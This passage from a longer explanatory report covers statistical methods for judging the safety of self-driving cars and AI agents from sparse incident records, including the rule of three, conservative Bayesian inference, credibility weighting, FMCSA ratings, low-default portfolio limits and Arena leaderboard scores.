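2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 = 6.25%

The factor of 2 is there because either agent could have had all the incidents. By convention, statisticians call a difference significant if two agents with the same incident rate would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A result of 5 against 0 narrowly misses that threshold. For 6 against 0, the chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3.1%, so the difference is significant.

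Dropping the factor of 2 would bring 5 against 0 down to 3.1% as well, but this is legitimate only if the rater had decided before seeing the data to test whether one named agent was worse. Raters who compare many parties need a stricter standard. Nine developers make 36 pairs, and even if all nine were equally safe, a 5% test could produce one or two "significant" differences by luck.

If two equally safe parties differ in exposure, the coin is no longer fair, and the chance that an incident falls to either party is proportional to its use. With 6 incidents in 10 million requests against 1 in 1 million, the second firm has one-eleventh of the total use. If the two firms were equally safe, it would have at least one of the 7 incidents 49% of the time. Dividing by use reversed the ranking, but the new order is little better than a guess. Of the two refund agents, the older one has twelve-thirteenths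 of the use. If both had the same incident rate, all 24 incidents would fall to the older one about 15% of the time, so the insurer can't tell which agent is safer either.

Failing to find a difference between two agents doesn't show that they are equally safe. If one agent's true incident rate is twice the other's and both have the same exposure, a rater needs roughly 70 incidents in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At rates of 2 and 4 incidents per million requests, that takes almost 12 million requests for each agent.

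### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

The rule of three led to a well-known result about self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far the cars must drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so with no deaths at all the answer is

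3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Google had by then cited about 1.4 million miles of road testing in evidence to Congress, around 0.5% of the distance needed. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the necessary miles, so test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety before launch.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes even more miles. In the RAND report's example, showing that a fleet's fatality rate is 20% below the human rate takes about 5 billion miles. A fleet with that rate would have around 43 deaths over that distance, so the calculation has to allow for deaths. Injuries are much more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet matches human drivers on injuries. Raters can therefore judge a fleet such as Waymo's on its crashes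 long before they can judge it on deaths.

The website Driverless Future argues that the RAND report should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash may kill several people. It reports 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, so counting deaths overstates human drivers' failure rate by about 9%. The correction is fair, but it slightly increases the miles needed. The website also calculates that 67 million miles would be enough at 50% confidence. This is a weak test because a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would pass it half the time.

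The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. To show a rate below 5 incidents per million requests, a firm needs 600,000 requests without an incident, which a busy agent can handle in weeks. To show a rate below one serious incident per 10 million requests, it needs 30 million without one. At half a million requests a month, that takes five years. If each version is in use for only 8 months, it will handle 4 million requests. Even if none of them led to a serious incident, the upper limit on that version's rate would be 7.5 per 10 million requests, far above the target.

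### Using what the assessor knew beforehand

The rule of three uses only the clean record. An insurer may also have test results, and an engineer may know that a simple, separately checked mechanism will stop the car if the main software fails. Bayesian statistics can take such knowledge into account. The assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the record. The update shifts probability toward the rates that make the record more likely.

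But few assessors can defend a complete prior. They might have good reasons for being 90% confident that a car meets its design target, but not for saying how that 90% is spread over the rates below the target. Statisticians often choose a mathematically convenient curve for this. The choice hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but it can determine the result when no failures have been recorded.

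Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the invented detail. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the work. The method has three steps:

1. State only the prior beliefs that the evidence can support.
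2. Among all the priors that fit those beliefs, find the one that gives the worst conclusion after the record is taken into account.
3. Report that conclusion.

In the paper's main example, a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its car is at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Before any road testing, the assessor makes only two assumptions. The first is 90% confidence that the car meets a target death rate 100 times lower than the human one. The second is certainty that the car's rate can't be below one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can always fail.

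The worst prior that fits these beliefs puts 90% of the probability exactly at the target and the remaining 10% just above the human rate. Cars just above the human rate are barely unsafe by the chosen standard, so they are the unsafe cars most likely to have a clean record.

Now suppose the car drives 69 million miles without a death. At the target rate, the chance of this is 99.3%. At the human rate, it is 47.1%. The assessor multiplies each chance by its prior probability:

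- safe car with a clean record: 0.9 × 0.993 = 0.893
- unsafe car with a clean record: 0.1 × 0.471 = 0.047

The safe car's share of the total is 0.893 ÷ 0.940, or 95%. So 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure, are enough. No other prior that fits the stated beliefs would give less than 95%.

The assessor needs fewer miles because they were already 90% confident that the car met the target, so the driving only had to add five percentage points. With 50% prior confidence, the same calculation requires about 273 million miles, close to RAND's 275 million, and with 10% it requires 476 million. RAND's 95% means that a car worse than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, whereas the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the car is safe enough, given the record and the prior beliefs.

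To support a stricter claim, of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the method requires about 190 million miles with no deaths, but 3.88 billion with one death, about 20 times as many. After a death, the worst prior changes. The 90% moves down to the floor of one death per 10¹⁵ miles, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence for the unsafe 10%. If the assessor had started with every rate equally likely, one death would require only 1.15 billion miles.

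The insurer can do the same for the newer refund agent. Suppose the agent's tests justify 80% confidence that its incident rate is at most 1 per million requests, and the insurer wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5 per million. Because of the reporting delay, the agent's incident-free record counts as 500,000 requests. The method gives 97% confidence, so the agent passes, although the rule of three alone gave an upper limit of 6 per million. If the prior confidence were 50% instead of 80%, the result would be 88% and the agent would fail. It needs a prior confidence of about 72% to pass.

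The insurer should therefore examine the evidence for the 80% at least as closely as the clean record. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing that evidence from simulations, checks on safety mechanisms, and the share of similar systems that turned out to be sound. In the 2019 paper, they say that justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars remains an unsolved problem. The problem is harder for AI agents because fewer comparable systems have long histories.

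The method has two limits. No amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than the original target, because the stated beliefs always allow the car to be exactly at the target. The worst prior also depends on the claim. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the worst prior for a different claim, that the software will handle a given number of future tasks without failing. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who uses one claim's worst prior for another claim will get an overly optimistic answer.

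### When the software changes

Zhao and colleagues also consider a company that has driven 69 million clean miles with version A of its software and then releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, the old miles count in full and B needs no testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The same figures apply to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

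Surprisingly, B needs more miles than the 69 million A needed starting from zero. This is because the assessor already had 90% confidence that A met the target, but can say only that B is probably no worse than A. Direct evidence that B also met the target would reduce the miles required.

A very long record for A can count against B. The worst prior includes the possibility that A is almost perfect and B is dangerous, and this possibility gets more weight the longer A drives without a death. Past a certain point, each extra clean mile for A increases the number of miles B has to drive.

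An insurer of AI agents faces this problem at every model update. Running the old and new versions on the same tests would help, but if failures occur only a few times in a million requests, a few hundred test requests are unlikely to justify 99% confidence that the new version is no worse.

### When failures come in bursts

All the calculations above assume that one mile or request doesn't affect the next. Salako and Zhao (2022) drop that assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Their model has one probability that the software fails on any task and another that it fails again straight after a failure. The assessor also states how likely it is that failures cluster.

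In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 tasks and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If tasks are independent, confidence in the 1-in-10,000 limit rises with each test the software passes and approaches certainty. But if the assessor has any suspicion that outcomes cluster, that confidence rises at first and then falls, even though the software keeps passing.

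Even good software should fail eventually. At one failure per 100,000 tasks, the chance of a million clean tests in a row is about 1 in 22,000. A system that tends to succeed or fail for very long stretches could easily produce that record if testing happened to begin in a good stretch. The longer the clean run, the better this explanation fits. In practice, the tests may have been too easy, or the checks may have missed the failures.

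A few isolated failures can therefore support more confidence than none, because they show that the software isn't stuck in one state. Even if some failures come in a row, confidence can still approach certainty, but it takes more testing. The fall in confidence also disappears if the software may have no faults at all, as with some simple protection systems in nuclear power stations, because a perfect system would run without failure for any length of time. Confidence is still limited in that case. If the assessor is 70% confident that the software is perfect and gives clustering a 10% chance, confidence can't rise above about 87.5%.

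AI agents are too complex for anyone to assume they are perfect. The requests they receive also often resemble one another. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the newer refund agent's million requests arrived in batches of 20 that always succeed or fail together. The insurer would have only 50,000 independent observations, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 60 failures per million requests instead of 3. Real requests are unlikely to be so closely linked, but an insurer can check how varied they were before relying on the full million.

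### When the operating record lacks detail

Operators often log that a failure occurred without recording what kind it was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) uses the example of a safety monitor that decides whether to intervene or let a self-driving car continue. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger. The paper examines whether a conservative assessment stays conservative if the log combines these two kinds of failure.

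With no failures on record, a log that omits failure types gives the same result as one that includes them, because there are no failures to combine. After a single failure, the results can differ greatly. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. To regain 95% confidence, the assessor needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions if the log doesn't give the mistake's type, and about 10 trillion if it does.

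The detailed log leads to the harsher result because a good monitor might almost never make one type of mistake. Once the assessor knows that this type has occurred, it becomes much more plausible that the monitor is bad. A log that gives only the total doesn't show which type occurred. In a variant where the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two types of mistake, no amount of further success restores confidence. An assessor who used the combined log would reach a far too optimistic result while believing it was cautious.

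When failure types are missing, Salako and Muhammad suggest that the assessor repeat the calculation for every possible split, such as two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each, and report the lowest confidence. Their analysis doesn't cover mislabelled failures or uncertain counts, which are common in incident records. For a refund agent, the two types might be refusing a valid refund and paying the wrong customer. An insurer that asks applicants to log these separately will sometimes get a less favourable result, but it will know which failure it is insuring against.

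## Combining a thin record with the records of similar parties

The insurer can use a conservative calculation to check whether the newer refund agent passes a limit, but to set a price it also needs a best estimate of the agent's rate. The agent's own record gives an estimate of zero. But other firms also run refund agents, and a new one will probably resemble them. Shrinkage therefore moves a party's own rate towards the average of similar parties, and moves it further when the party's record is thinner.

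### The credibility estimate

The usual formula is the work of the Swiss actuaries Hans Bühlmann and Erwin Straub, who published it in 1970:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group rate

Z = w ÷ (w + K)

Z is the credibility weight, the share from 0 to 1 given to a party's own record. The exposure is w, and K is the variance within parties divided by the variance between them. The variance within parties measures how much chance moves a party's measured rate over one unit of exposure, and the variance between parties measures how much their true rates differ. K is large when the parties hardly differ, so everyone gets roughly the group rate, and small when they differ a lot, so even a short record gets noticeable weight.

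The formula for Z is the one that makes the average squared error as small as possible. Call the variance within parties s² and the variance between them t². A party's own rate misses its true rate by a squared error of s² ÷ w on average, because luck averages out as exposure grows. The group rate misses by t², however much exposure the party has. The error of the blend is therefore

Z² × s² ÷ w + (1 − Z)² × t²

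This is smallest when Z = t² ÷ (t² + s² ÷ w), which equals w ÷ (w + s² ÷ t²).

For the refund agents, suppose the insurer has records for 20 similar agents with 1 million requests each. They average 2 incidents per million, and their measured rates have a variance of 3. Under the Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its expected value, so chance accounts for 2 of the 3. The remaining 1 comes from real differences between agents, and K is 2 ÷ 1, or 2 million requests. With only a few agents, the subtraction can give a negative number, and the insurer then has no evidence that the agents differ.

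The newer agent has handled 1 million requests, so its Z is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or one-third. Its estimate is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 2, or about 1.3 incidents per million. This is the rate it would have if it had handled another 2 million requests and had 4 incidents, matching the group's rate. The older agent's Z is 12/14, or about 0.86, but its own rate equals the group's, so its estimate stays at 2 per million. If the reporting delay means the newer agent's incident-free record counts as only 500,000 requests, its Z falls to 0.2 and its estimate rises to 1.6 per million.

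### Who gains and who loses

For agents with 1 million requests, the average squared error is 2 if the insurer uses each agent's own rate, 1 if it uses the group rate for all of them, and 0.67 if it blends the two. An insurer that covers hundreds of agents benefits from the smaller error because it needs its premiums to be right overall, even though some estimates will be too high and others too low.

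Blending may not benefit an individual firm. If its agent's true rate is 0.5 incidents per million requests, the blend will give it 1.5 on average after a million requests, so a careful firm is rated worse because of its competitors' incidents. An agent with a true rate of 6 per million will get about 3.3 on average and will usually be rated below a limit of 5 that it actually exceeds, which harms its customers. In this example, the blend has a smaller expected error than the raw rate only for agents with true rates between about 0.8 and 5.2 per million.

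The harm to a good newcomer shrinks as its record grows, but it may not survive long enough to benefit. An insurer can reasonably use the blended estimate to price a large book of policies. A regulator that wants to declare one firm unsafe, or certify it as safe, needs more evidence about that firm.

### Waymo's crashes in four cities

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied the formula to Waymo's driverless taxis. The crashes come from reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, and cover June 2025 to April 2026. Waymo's cars had 648 crashes in four cities over an estimated 116 million miles, or 5.59 per million miles. The rates below are also per million miles:

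| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Z | Own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.62 | 134 | 0.455 | 2.87 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.37 | 254 | 0.394 | 6.98 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.72 | 186 | 0.315 | 7.23 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.29 | 74 | 0.115 | 10.15 | 6.12 |

The paper lists Phoenix's own rate as 2.90, but the city's crashes and miles give 2.87. The paper doesn't state K, but readers can calculate it from any row using K = w × (1 − Z) ÷ Z. For Austin, that is 7.29 × 0.885 ÷ 0.115, or about 56 million miles, and the other three cities give the same figure.

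Austin's estimate is 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1. Its own rate is 40% higher than Los Angeles's, but after shrinkage their estimates are almost equal. San Francisco's own rate is lower than either, but its estimate is the highest of the four because its longer record gives more weight to its own above-average rate. The estimates for these three cities are within 0.03 of one another, so ranking them would be pointless.

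These are crash rates, not claim rates, and the regulator's file includes crashes that were someone else's fault. Jang puts Waymo's rate of liability claims in earlier data at about 0.43 per million miles, less than a tenth of the crash rate.

### How much depends on K

With a K of 56 million miles, even Phoenix's record gets less than half the weight. K would be much smaller if Poisson luck were the only source of variation within a city. The variance within cities would then be 5.59 for each million miles, and the standard Bühlmann–Straub calculation would give a variance of about 7.8 between cities and a K of 0.7 million miles. Austin's Z would rise from 0.115 to 0.91, and its estimate from 6.12 to 9.7.

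Jang measures the variance within each city by comparing crash rates across software versions and quarters of the year. By the same standard calculation, a K of 56 million implies a variance about 25 times what Poisson luck would produce. Some excess is plausible, because traffic and weather change with the seasons and Waymo updates its software. But part of it may come from how the miles were divided among software versions. The paper has miles for each city but not for each version, and one version accounts for roughly 99% of the crashes. If the calculation assigned the rare versions more miles than they drove, their crash rates would look much too low and the main version's much too high, which would inflate the variance within cities and lower Z.

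Austin's crash count is also evidence against the strong shrinkage. At 6.12 crashes per million miles, Austin would have had about 45 crashes, but it had 74. Under the Poisson model, a count that high would occur less than once in 10,000 such periods.

Austin's own rate could also be wrong because its mileage is an estimate. Jang estimates each city's miles from its share of all the miles Waymo had driven in the four cities by December 2025, and Austin's share was 6.3%. Austin is a newer market than Phoenix, so its share of recent miles was probably larger. If it was 12%, Austin's rate would be 5.3, slightly below the average. Shrinkage allows for luck in the crash count, but correcting an error in the mileage requires better mileage data.

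Finally, four cities are too few to measure how much cities differ. Even if the true rate of each were known and the rates followed a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the variance between cities would run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. K could then be anywhere from about 4 million to 175 million miles, and Austin's estimate anywhere from 8.5 to 5.8. A rater with so few parties should publish the result for several values of K. If a party passes under some of these values and fails under others, the data are not enough to determine whether it passes.

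### Models with several levels

The basic formula treats a city's risk as steady and all cities as equally similar. A hierarchical model relaxes both assumptions by estimating several kinds of difference at once. In Jang's version,

log of crash rate = baseline + road and weather features + city effect + version effect + city-and-version effect

The model shrinks each of the last three effects towards zero, with a strength estimated from the data. If versions differ a lot but cities do not, for example, it shrinks the city effects more. The last effect allows for a version that does well in Phoenix but badly in San Francisco.

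A further refinement gives more weight to the records of similar cities. Jang trained a small neural network on road layouts, population data and records of human drivers' crashes to score the similarity of each pair of cities, with 1 meaning identical. Austin and Phoenix score 0.91, and Boston and San Francisco 0.87. A rater could score the similarity of AI agents using features such as the model, the tools and the type of customer.

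Jang tested the models by leaving out each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. The score is a log-likelihood, and values closer to zero are better. A single rate for all cities scored −133, and the hierarchical model without similarity scored −28. Three versions with different measures of similarity scored about −30, so adding similarity brought no visible benefit. In Jang's simulations, the test needed about twelve cities for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage of the learned similarity scores over a simpler measure. Those simulations assume that the learned scores are correct, so they can't show whether the scores work.

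The paper says that partial pooling outperformed "no pooling", but the worse-performing model in the table pools all the cities completely. That model did badly partly because it allowed for no differences between cities, which made its predictions far too confident. Phoenix alone accounted for 87 of the 133 points it lost.

### Forecasts for cities with no record

The hierarchical model can also estimate the crash rate for a city where Waymo has no record. Jang's median forecasts are 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston. These are surprisingly low, since the average for the existing cities is 5.59 and even Phoenix has 2.87.

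The forecasts appear to leave out the effect of the software version. The published formula for a new city adds the baseline, the city's features and the city effect, but no version effect. For the version involved in almost all the crashes, that effect is 1.81 on the logarithmic scale, which multiplies the rate by e^1.81, or about 6.1. Including it raises the three medians to roughly 4.2, 6.0 and 7.2, much closer to Waymo's actual record. A full recalculation would change these numbers somewhat, because the model estimates the baseline and the version effect together.

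An insurer that priced from the published medians would charge about a sixth of the appropriate amount. It would also misread the first results, because the paper treats three crashes in the first million miles as a bad outcome, whereas a car with Waymo's average rate would have five or six. An insurer of AI agents could make the same mistake with a new deployment of an existing model if its forecast left out that model's record.

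### Choosing the group for a newcomer

When a party has almost no record, its estimate depends largely on the choice of group. This choice has long been disputed in health care. Medicare's public reports on hospital death rates have used a hierarchical model that moves hospitals with few patients towards the average for all hospitals. Critics object that, for conditions such as heart attacks, hospitals that treat few patients tend to have higher death rates, so the model makes them look safer than they typically are. The critics would move each hospital towards the average for hospitals with a similar number of patients.

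In an invented example, the death rate is 12% across all hospitals and 16% across small ones. One small hospital has a measured rate of 15% and a Z of 0.1, so its own record gets a tenth of the weight in its estimate. Shrinking its rate towards the rate for all hospitals gives 12.3%, while shrinking it towards the rate for small hospitals gives 15.9%.

Defenders of the overall average reply that a hospital should not start with a worse figure just because it is small. This objection is serious if the rating decides who gets paid or punished, since a good small hospital can do little about its group. But a patient who wants to know where they are more likely to survive needs the best prediction, and if size predicts deaths, leaving it out misleads them.

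A rater can reasonably use the average for small hospitals to estimate a small hospital's death rate, but should not then grade the hospital only against other small ones. Calling it "average" on that basis hides the difference between small and large hospitals that the estimate was meant to reveal.

The choice of comparison group also matters for the newer refund agent. If agents in their first three months have more incidents than established ones, these new agents are the better group for predicting its rate. Suppose they average 4 incidents per million requests, and the variance between their rates is also 4. K is then 1 million requests, the refund agent's Z is one-half, and its estimate is 2 per million, the same as the older agent's. With the wider group, the same record gave an estimate of 1.3, which was better than the older agent's.

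A narrower group should resemble the newcomer more closely, but it also provides less data for estimating the average and K. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US truck and bus companies, refused a request from bus companies to compare motorcoach operators only with one another. In *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024), the agency explains that only 1,963 of the 764,117 companies it assesses run motorcoaches, which it considers too few for stable comparisons. Raters of AI developers have even fewer cases to work with.

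The rater should choose the group, because the newcomer would pick the one with the lowest average incident rate. The rater should choose before looking at the newcomer's results, and also publish the estimate for at least one reasonable alternative group. If only firms with few incidents agreed to share data, the estimate for every newcomer will be too favorable.

### Giving no rating at all

A rater can also refuse to rate anyone with too little data. FMCSA has done this since it introduced its scoring system for truck and bus companies in 2010. The system ranks companies by percentile in several categories, based on their crashes and the violations found at roadside inspections. FMCSA uses the results to decide whom to warn or investigate. Companies without enough inspections receive no percentile.

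*Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), a National Academies review that Congress ordered, found the system's general approach sound. But the minimum-data rules left a substantial portion of companies without a score, and the review panel preferred to include these companies and build the uncertainty into the ranking.

It proposed an item response model, a method that testing organisations use to score exams. In an exam, a hard question separates strong students from weak ones better than a question that everyone gets right. The panel treated each of 899 possible violations as a question and each company's safety as the ability to be measured. In simplified form,

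ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b − a × safety

where p is the chance that an inspection finds the violation, b reflects how common the violation is, and a reflects how well it separates safe companies from unsafe ones. An average company has a safety score of 0, and most companies fall between −2 and 2. If an average company has a 10% chance of a certain violation and a is 1, the chance is 23% for a company with a score of −1 and 4% for one with a score of 1. If a is 0, the violation reveals nothing about safety. The model learns these weights from the data, although experts can suggest starting values.

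The model shrinks safety scores toward the average because it assumes they follow a normal distribution around 0. A company with one inspection therefore gets a score fairly close to average and a wide interval around it. The National Academies panel said the model could produce a score and an interval for every company with at least one inspection. The model could also give the probability that a company is among the worst.

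FMCSA built and tested such a model, then rejected it. FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023) gives five reasons:

- The model was biased towards flagging small companies with few inspections and little time on the road. With the old system's minimum-data rules and size groups added, it produced similar results to the old system.
- In the category for unsafe driving, it did not adjust for miles or number of vehicles, and it flagged companies with much lower crash rates than the old system did.
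- Most companies and members of the public would not understand it.
- A company could not calculate its own score or see which violations had affected it.
- It took four weeks to run, compared with two days.

The first reason is unexpected, since shrinkage should move small companies towards the average. It may partly reflect the different purposes of regulators and customers. A small company can have a high crash rate per mile and still cause few crashes, so a regulator with a limited number of investigators may prefer to visit a larger one, while a customer choosing a haulier cares about the rate. The second problem looks fixable, because the panel's design already used miles to model how often companies are inspected, and a later version could use them for unsafe driving too. Better software might also solve the problem of running time.

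FMCSA's concerns about whether people would understand IRT are harder to answer. A firm that loses business over a rating will want to check the calculation, and it can check the credibility formula with a calculator. Transport Topics' *Transportation Experts Divided on FMCSA’s Rejection of IRT* reports that some data experts, including members of the panel, saw the rejection as a lost opportunity. FMCSA kept to its decision in November 2024. Of the seven commenters who addressed the decision, five supported it, while the Truck Safety Coalition wanted IRT to run alongside the existing system.

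FMCSA also announced that, in five categories, a company will get a percentile only if inspectors have cited it for a violation in the past 12 months. This directs investigators towards recent problems and helps small companies leave old mistakes behind. But a missing percentile can then mean either that inspectors found nothing wrong in twenty inspections or that they have not inspected the company. Two safety groups objected that the rule does not account for uninspected companies. FMCSA replied that it audits all new interstate companies and encourages inspectors to stop vehicles from companies with little recent history.

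A missing rating is therefore most useful as a trigger for collecting more evidence. For example, an AI rater could require an unrated agent to take a set of tests within a month. The rater should also publish the reason for the gap, since "no incidents in 10 million requests" and "no data" are very different. An insurer that wants to offer cover can't leave the estimate blank, because it has to set a price.

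A minimum also creates a sudden jump, because an agent one request short of the threshold gets no rating and the next request gives its record full weight. The credibility weight, Z, rises gradually. If a rater needs a cut-off, it could require a Z of at least one-half, so that a party's own record counts for at least as much as its group's. Z reaches one-half when exposure equals K, which is 2 million requests in the first refund example. This rule would rate none of Waymo's cities if K is 56 million miles and all of them if K is 0.7 million. Publishing Z next to each rating would show readers how much of the rating comes from the party's own record.

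### Grades with no failures in any of them

Shrinkage doesn't help when every party in the group has a clean record, because the group's observed failure rate is also zero. Banks have this problem with their safest borrowers, such as governments and other banks, which may go for years without a default. Banking rules still require banks to estimate the chance of default for each grade of borrower.

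Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, solve it with one assumption: the bank has put the grades in the right order. In their example, a bank has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in B and 300 in C, with A the safest. Nobody defaults in a year. The true chance of default in A can't be higher than in B, and the chance in B can't be higher than in C. The most cautious view of A is therefore that it is no better than C. All three grades would then have the same chance of default, p, and the bank has 800 borrowers without a default as evidence about A. The upper limit at 90% confidence is the p that satisfies

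(1 − p)⁸⁰⁰ = 0.10

which is 0.29%. For B, the bank can use the 700 borrowers in B and C, but not those in A, because A may be safer. For C it has only C's own 300. The other columns show what happens if B has two defaults and C has one, or if defaults tend to occur together:

| Grade | Borrowers used | No defaults | Three defaults | No defaults, but correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.29% | 0.83% | 0.86% |
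| B | 700 | 0.33% | 0.95% | 0.96% |
| C | 300 | 0.76% | 1.29% | 1.89% |

Grade A's 100 borrowers alone would give an upper limit of 2.28%. Using the order of the grades reduces that limit by a factor of eight, without assuming how much safer A is than C.

These are cautious limits rather than best estimates. With three defaults among 800 borrowers, the overall default rate is 0.375%, yet even at 50% confidence all three limits are higher, starting at 0.46% for A. Pluto and Tasche suggest scaling the limits down, which keeps the grades in order. The limits also depend heavily on the confidence level. With no defaults, the limit for A is 0.09% at 50% confidence and 0.86% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche favour moderate levels, but say the choice will need expert judgement and that supervisors may want to set one level for all banks.

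The column for correlated defaults assumes that borrowers' fortunes depend partly on a shared factor, such as the state of the economy. A clean year is then weaker evidence, because it may just have been a good year for everybody. At 90% confidence, this assumption triples A's limit. A longer record lowers the limit considerably. In a five-year version of the model, A's limit after five clean years is 0.11%.

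*Estimation of Default Probability for Low Default Portfolios* (Dzidzevičiūtė, 2012) compared several methods on data from a Lithuanian credit register and rated the version without correlation as one of the three most suitable. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2013) suggested an alternative to the upper limits, a Bayesian estimate that starts from a neutral prior.

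### What the method would need for AI

The same arithmetic works with requests in place of borrowers. Suppose an insurer grades its refund agents A, B and C, and the three grades have handled 1 million, 4 million and 3 million requests without an incident. At 90% confidence, the rule of three uses 2.3 (ln 10) instead of 3. The resulting upper bounds are 0.29 incidents per million requests for A, 0.33 for B and 0.77 for C.

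The insurer would need good reason to trust the order of the grades. Practice grades could supply an order, but only if better practices lead to fewer incidents. If the agents in A are actually the most dangerous, the insurer can use only A's own million requests, and the limit for A should be 2.3 per million, eight times higher. The insurer can't detect this mistake from a clean record, because a record with no incidents is consistent with any order. Once incidents occur, more of them in A than in C would be a warning, but Pluto and Tasche leave open how many it takes to reject the order.

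The incidents would also have to be reasonably independent, or the insurer would have to estimate how closely they are linked. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments depend on three providers of underlying models. In the extreme case where all deployments on one provider's model fail together, 800 deployments across three providers would count as three observations. The 90% limit on the yearly chance of failure would then be 54%, compared with 0.29% for 800 independent deployments. Real failures are less closely linked than that, but insurers have no long history from which to estimate the correlation. They also cannot wait for five years without a failure if a typical version lasts 8 months.

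A loan default is also easier to observe than an AI incident, because a lender finds out when a borrower stops paying. The limits for the refund agents would have to rise to allow for unrecorded incidents.

Rating the developers themselves would be even harder because there are so few. If nine developers went a year without a serious incident, the method could count all nine clean years towards the developer with the best grade. Even if the developers were ranked correctly and their incidents were completely independent, the 90% upper limit on that developer's chance of a serious incident would be 23% a year.

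## Rating systems from few tests, comparisons or transactions

A model may collect thousands of votes, user ratings or test results without having a serious incident in its whole service life. A rater can use these records much sooner than incident records, but they measure harm less directly. For example, someone comparing two refund agents may prefer the friendlier answer even if it promises a refund the firm doesn't offer.

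### Scores from head-to-head votes

Arena is a public leaderboard for AI models. Users submit a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) outlines. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each AI model gets a single score, and the gap between two scores gives the expected share of wins:

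chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, the figure that *RSI Arena* (2026) quotes for its own leaderboard, which uses the same method. A lead of 200 points gives 76%.

Under this formula, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, then A should beat C four times as often as it loses, or 80% of the time. A new model can therefore be rated without being compared with every other model. Suppose voters compare it 500 times with a model scored at 1,400 and 500 times with one scored at 1,500, and prefer it in 600 of the 1,000 comparisons. Its score is then about 1,522, the score at which the formula predicts 600 wins.

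### How many votes a new model needs

If a model wins a share p of n votes, the 95% margin of error on that share is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin is widest at p = 0.5. To get it down to 5 percentage points, n must be at least 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05², or 385 votes. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes. For a model that wins about half its votes against opponents with well-established scores, the margins are:

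| Votes | Margin on the win share (percentage points) | Margin on the score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±69 |
| 385 | ±5.0 | ±35 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±22 |
| 4,000 | ±1.5 | ±11 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±7 |

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena collects votes on a new model until its rating stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more, and then adds the model to the leaderboard. If it collected the votes before the model's public release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Under an earlier version of the *Leaderboard Policy* of LMArena (the site's former name), models with wide confidence intervals were more likely to be selected for voting, so new models got extra votes while their ratings were least certain. Public models now usually have equal chances of selection.

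After 1,000 votes, a model's Arena score can still be off by about 20 points by chance. In one case Arena discusses, the same model was entered twice and scored 1,069 and 1,054, with margins of roughly 20 to 27 points. To show this uncertainty, Arena publishes a rank spread next to each rank, giving the best and worst positions the models' intervals allow.

Those spreads can cover much of a leaderboard. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament between 11 coding agents, no two adjacent agents could be distinguished at the 95% level, and the leader could have been anywhere from first to fifth. Two of the agents ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with different surrounding software. One ranked between first and sixth, and the other between seventh and ninth. A buyer who knew only which model an agent used could therefore badly misjudge its rank.

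### Comparing a new version with the old one

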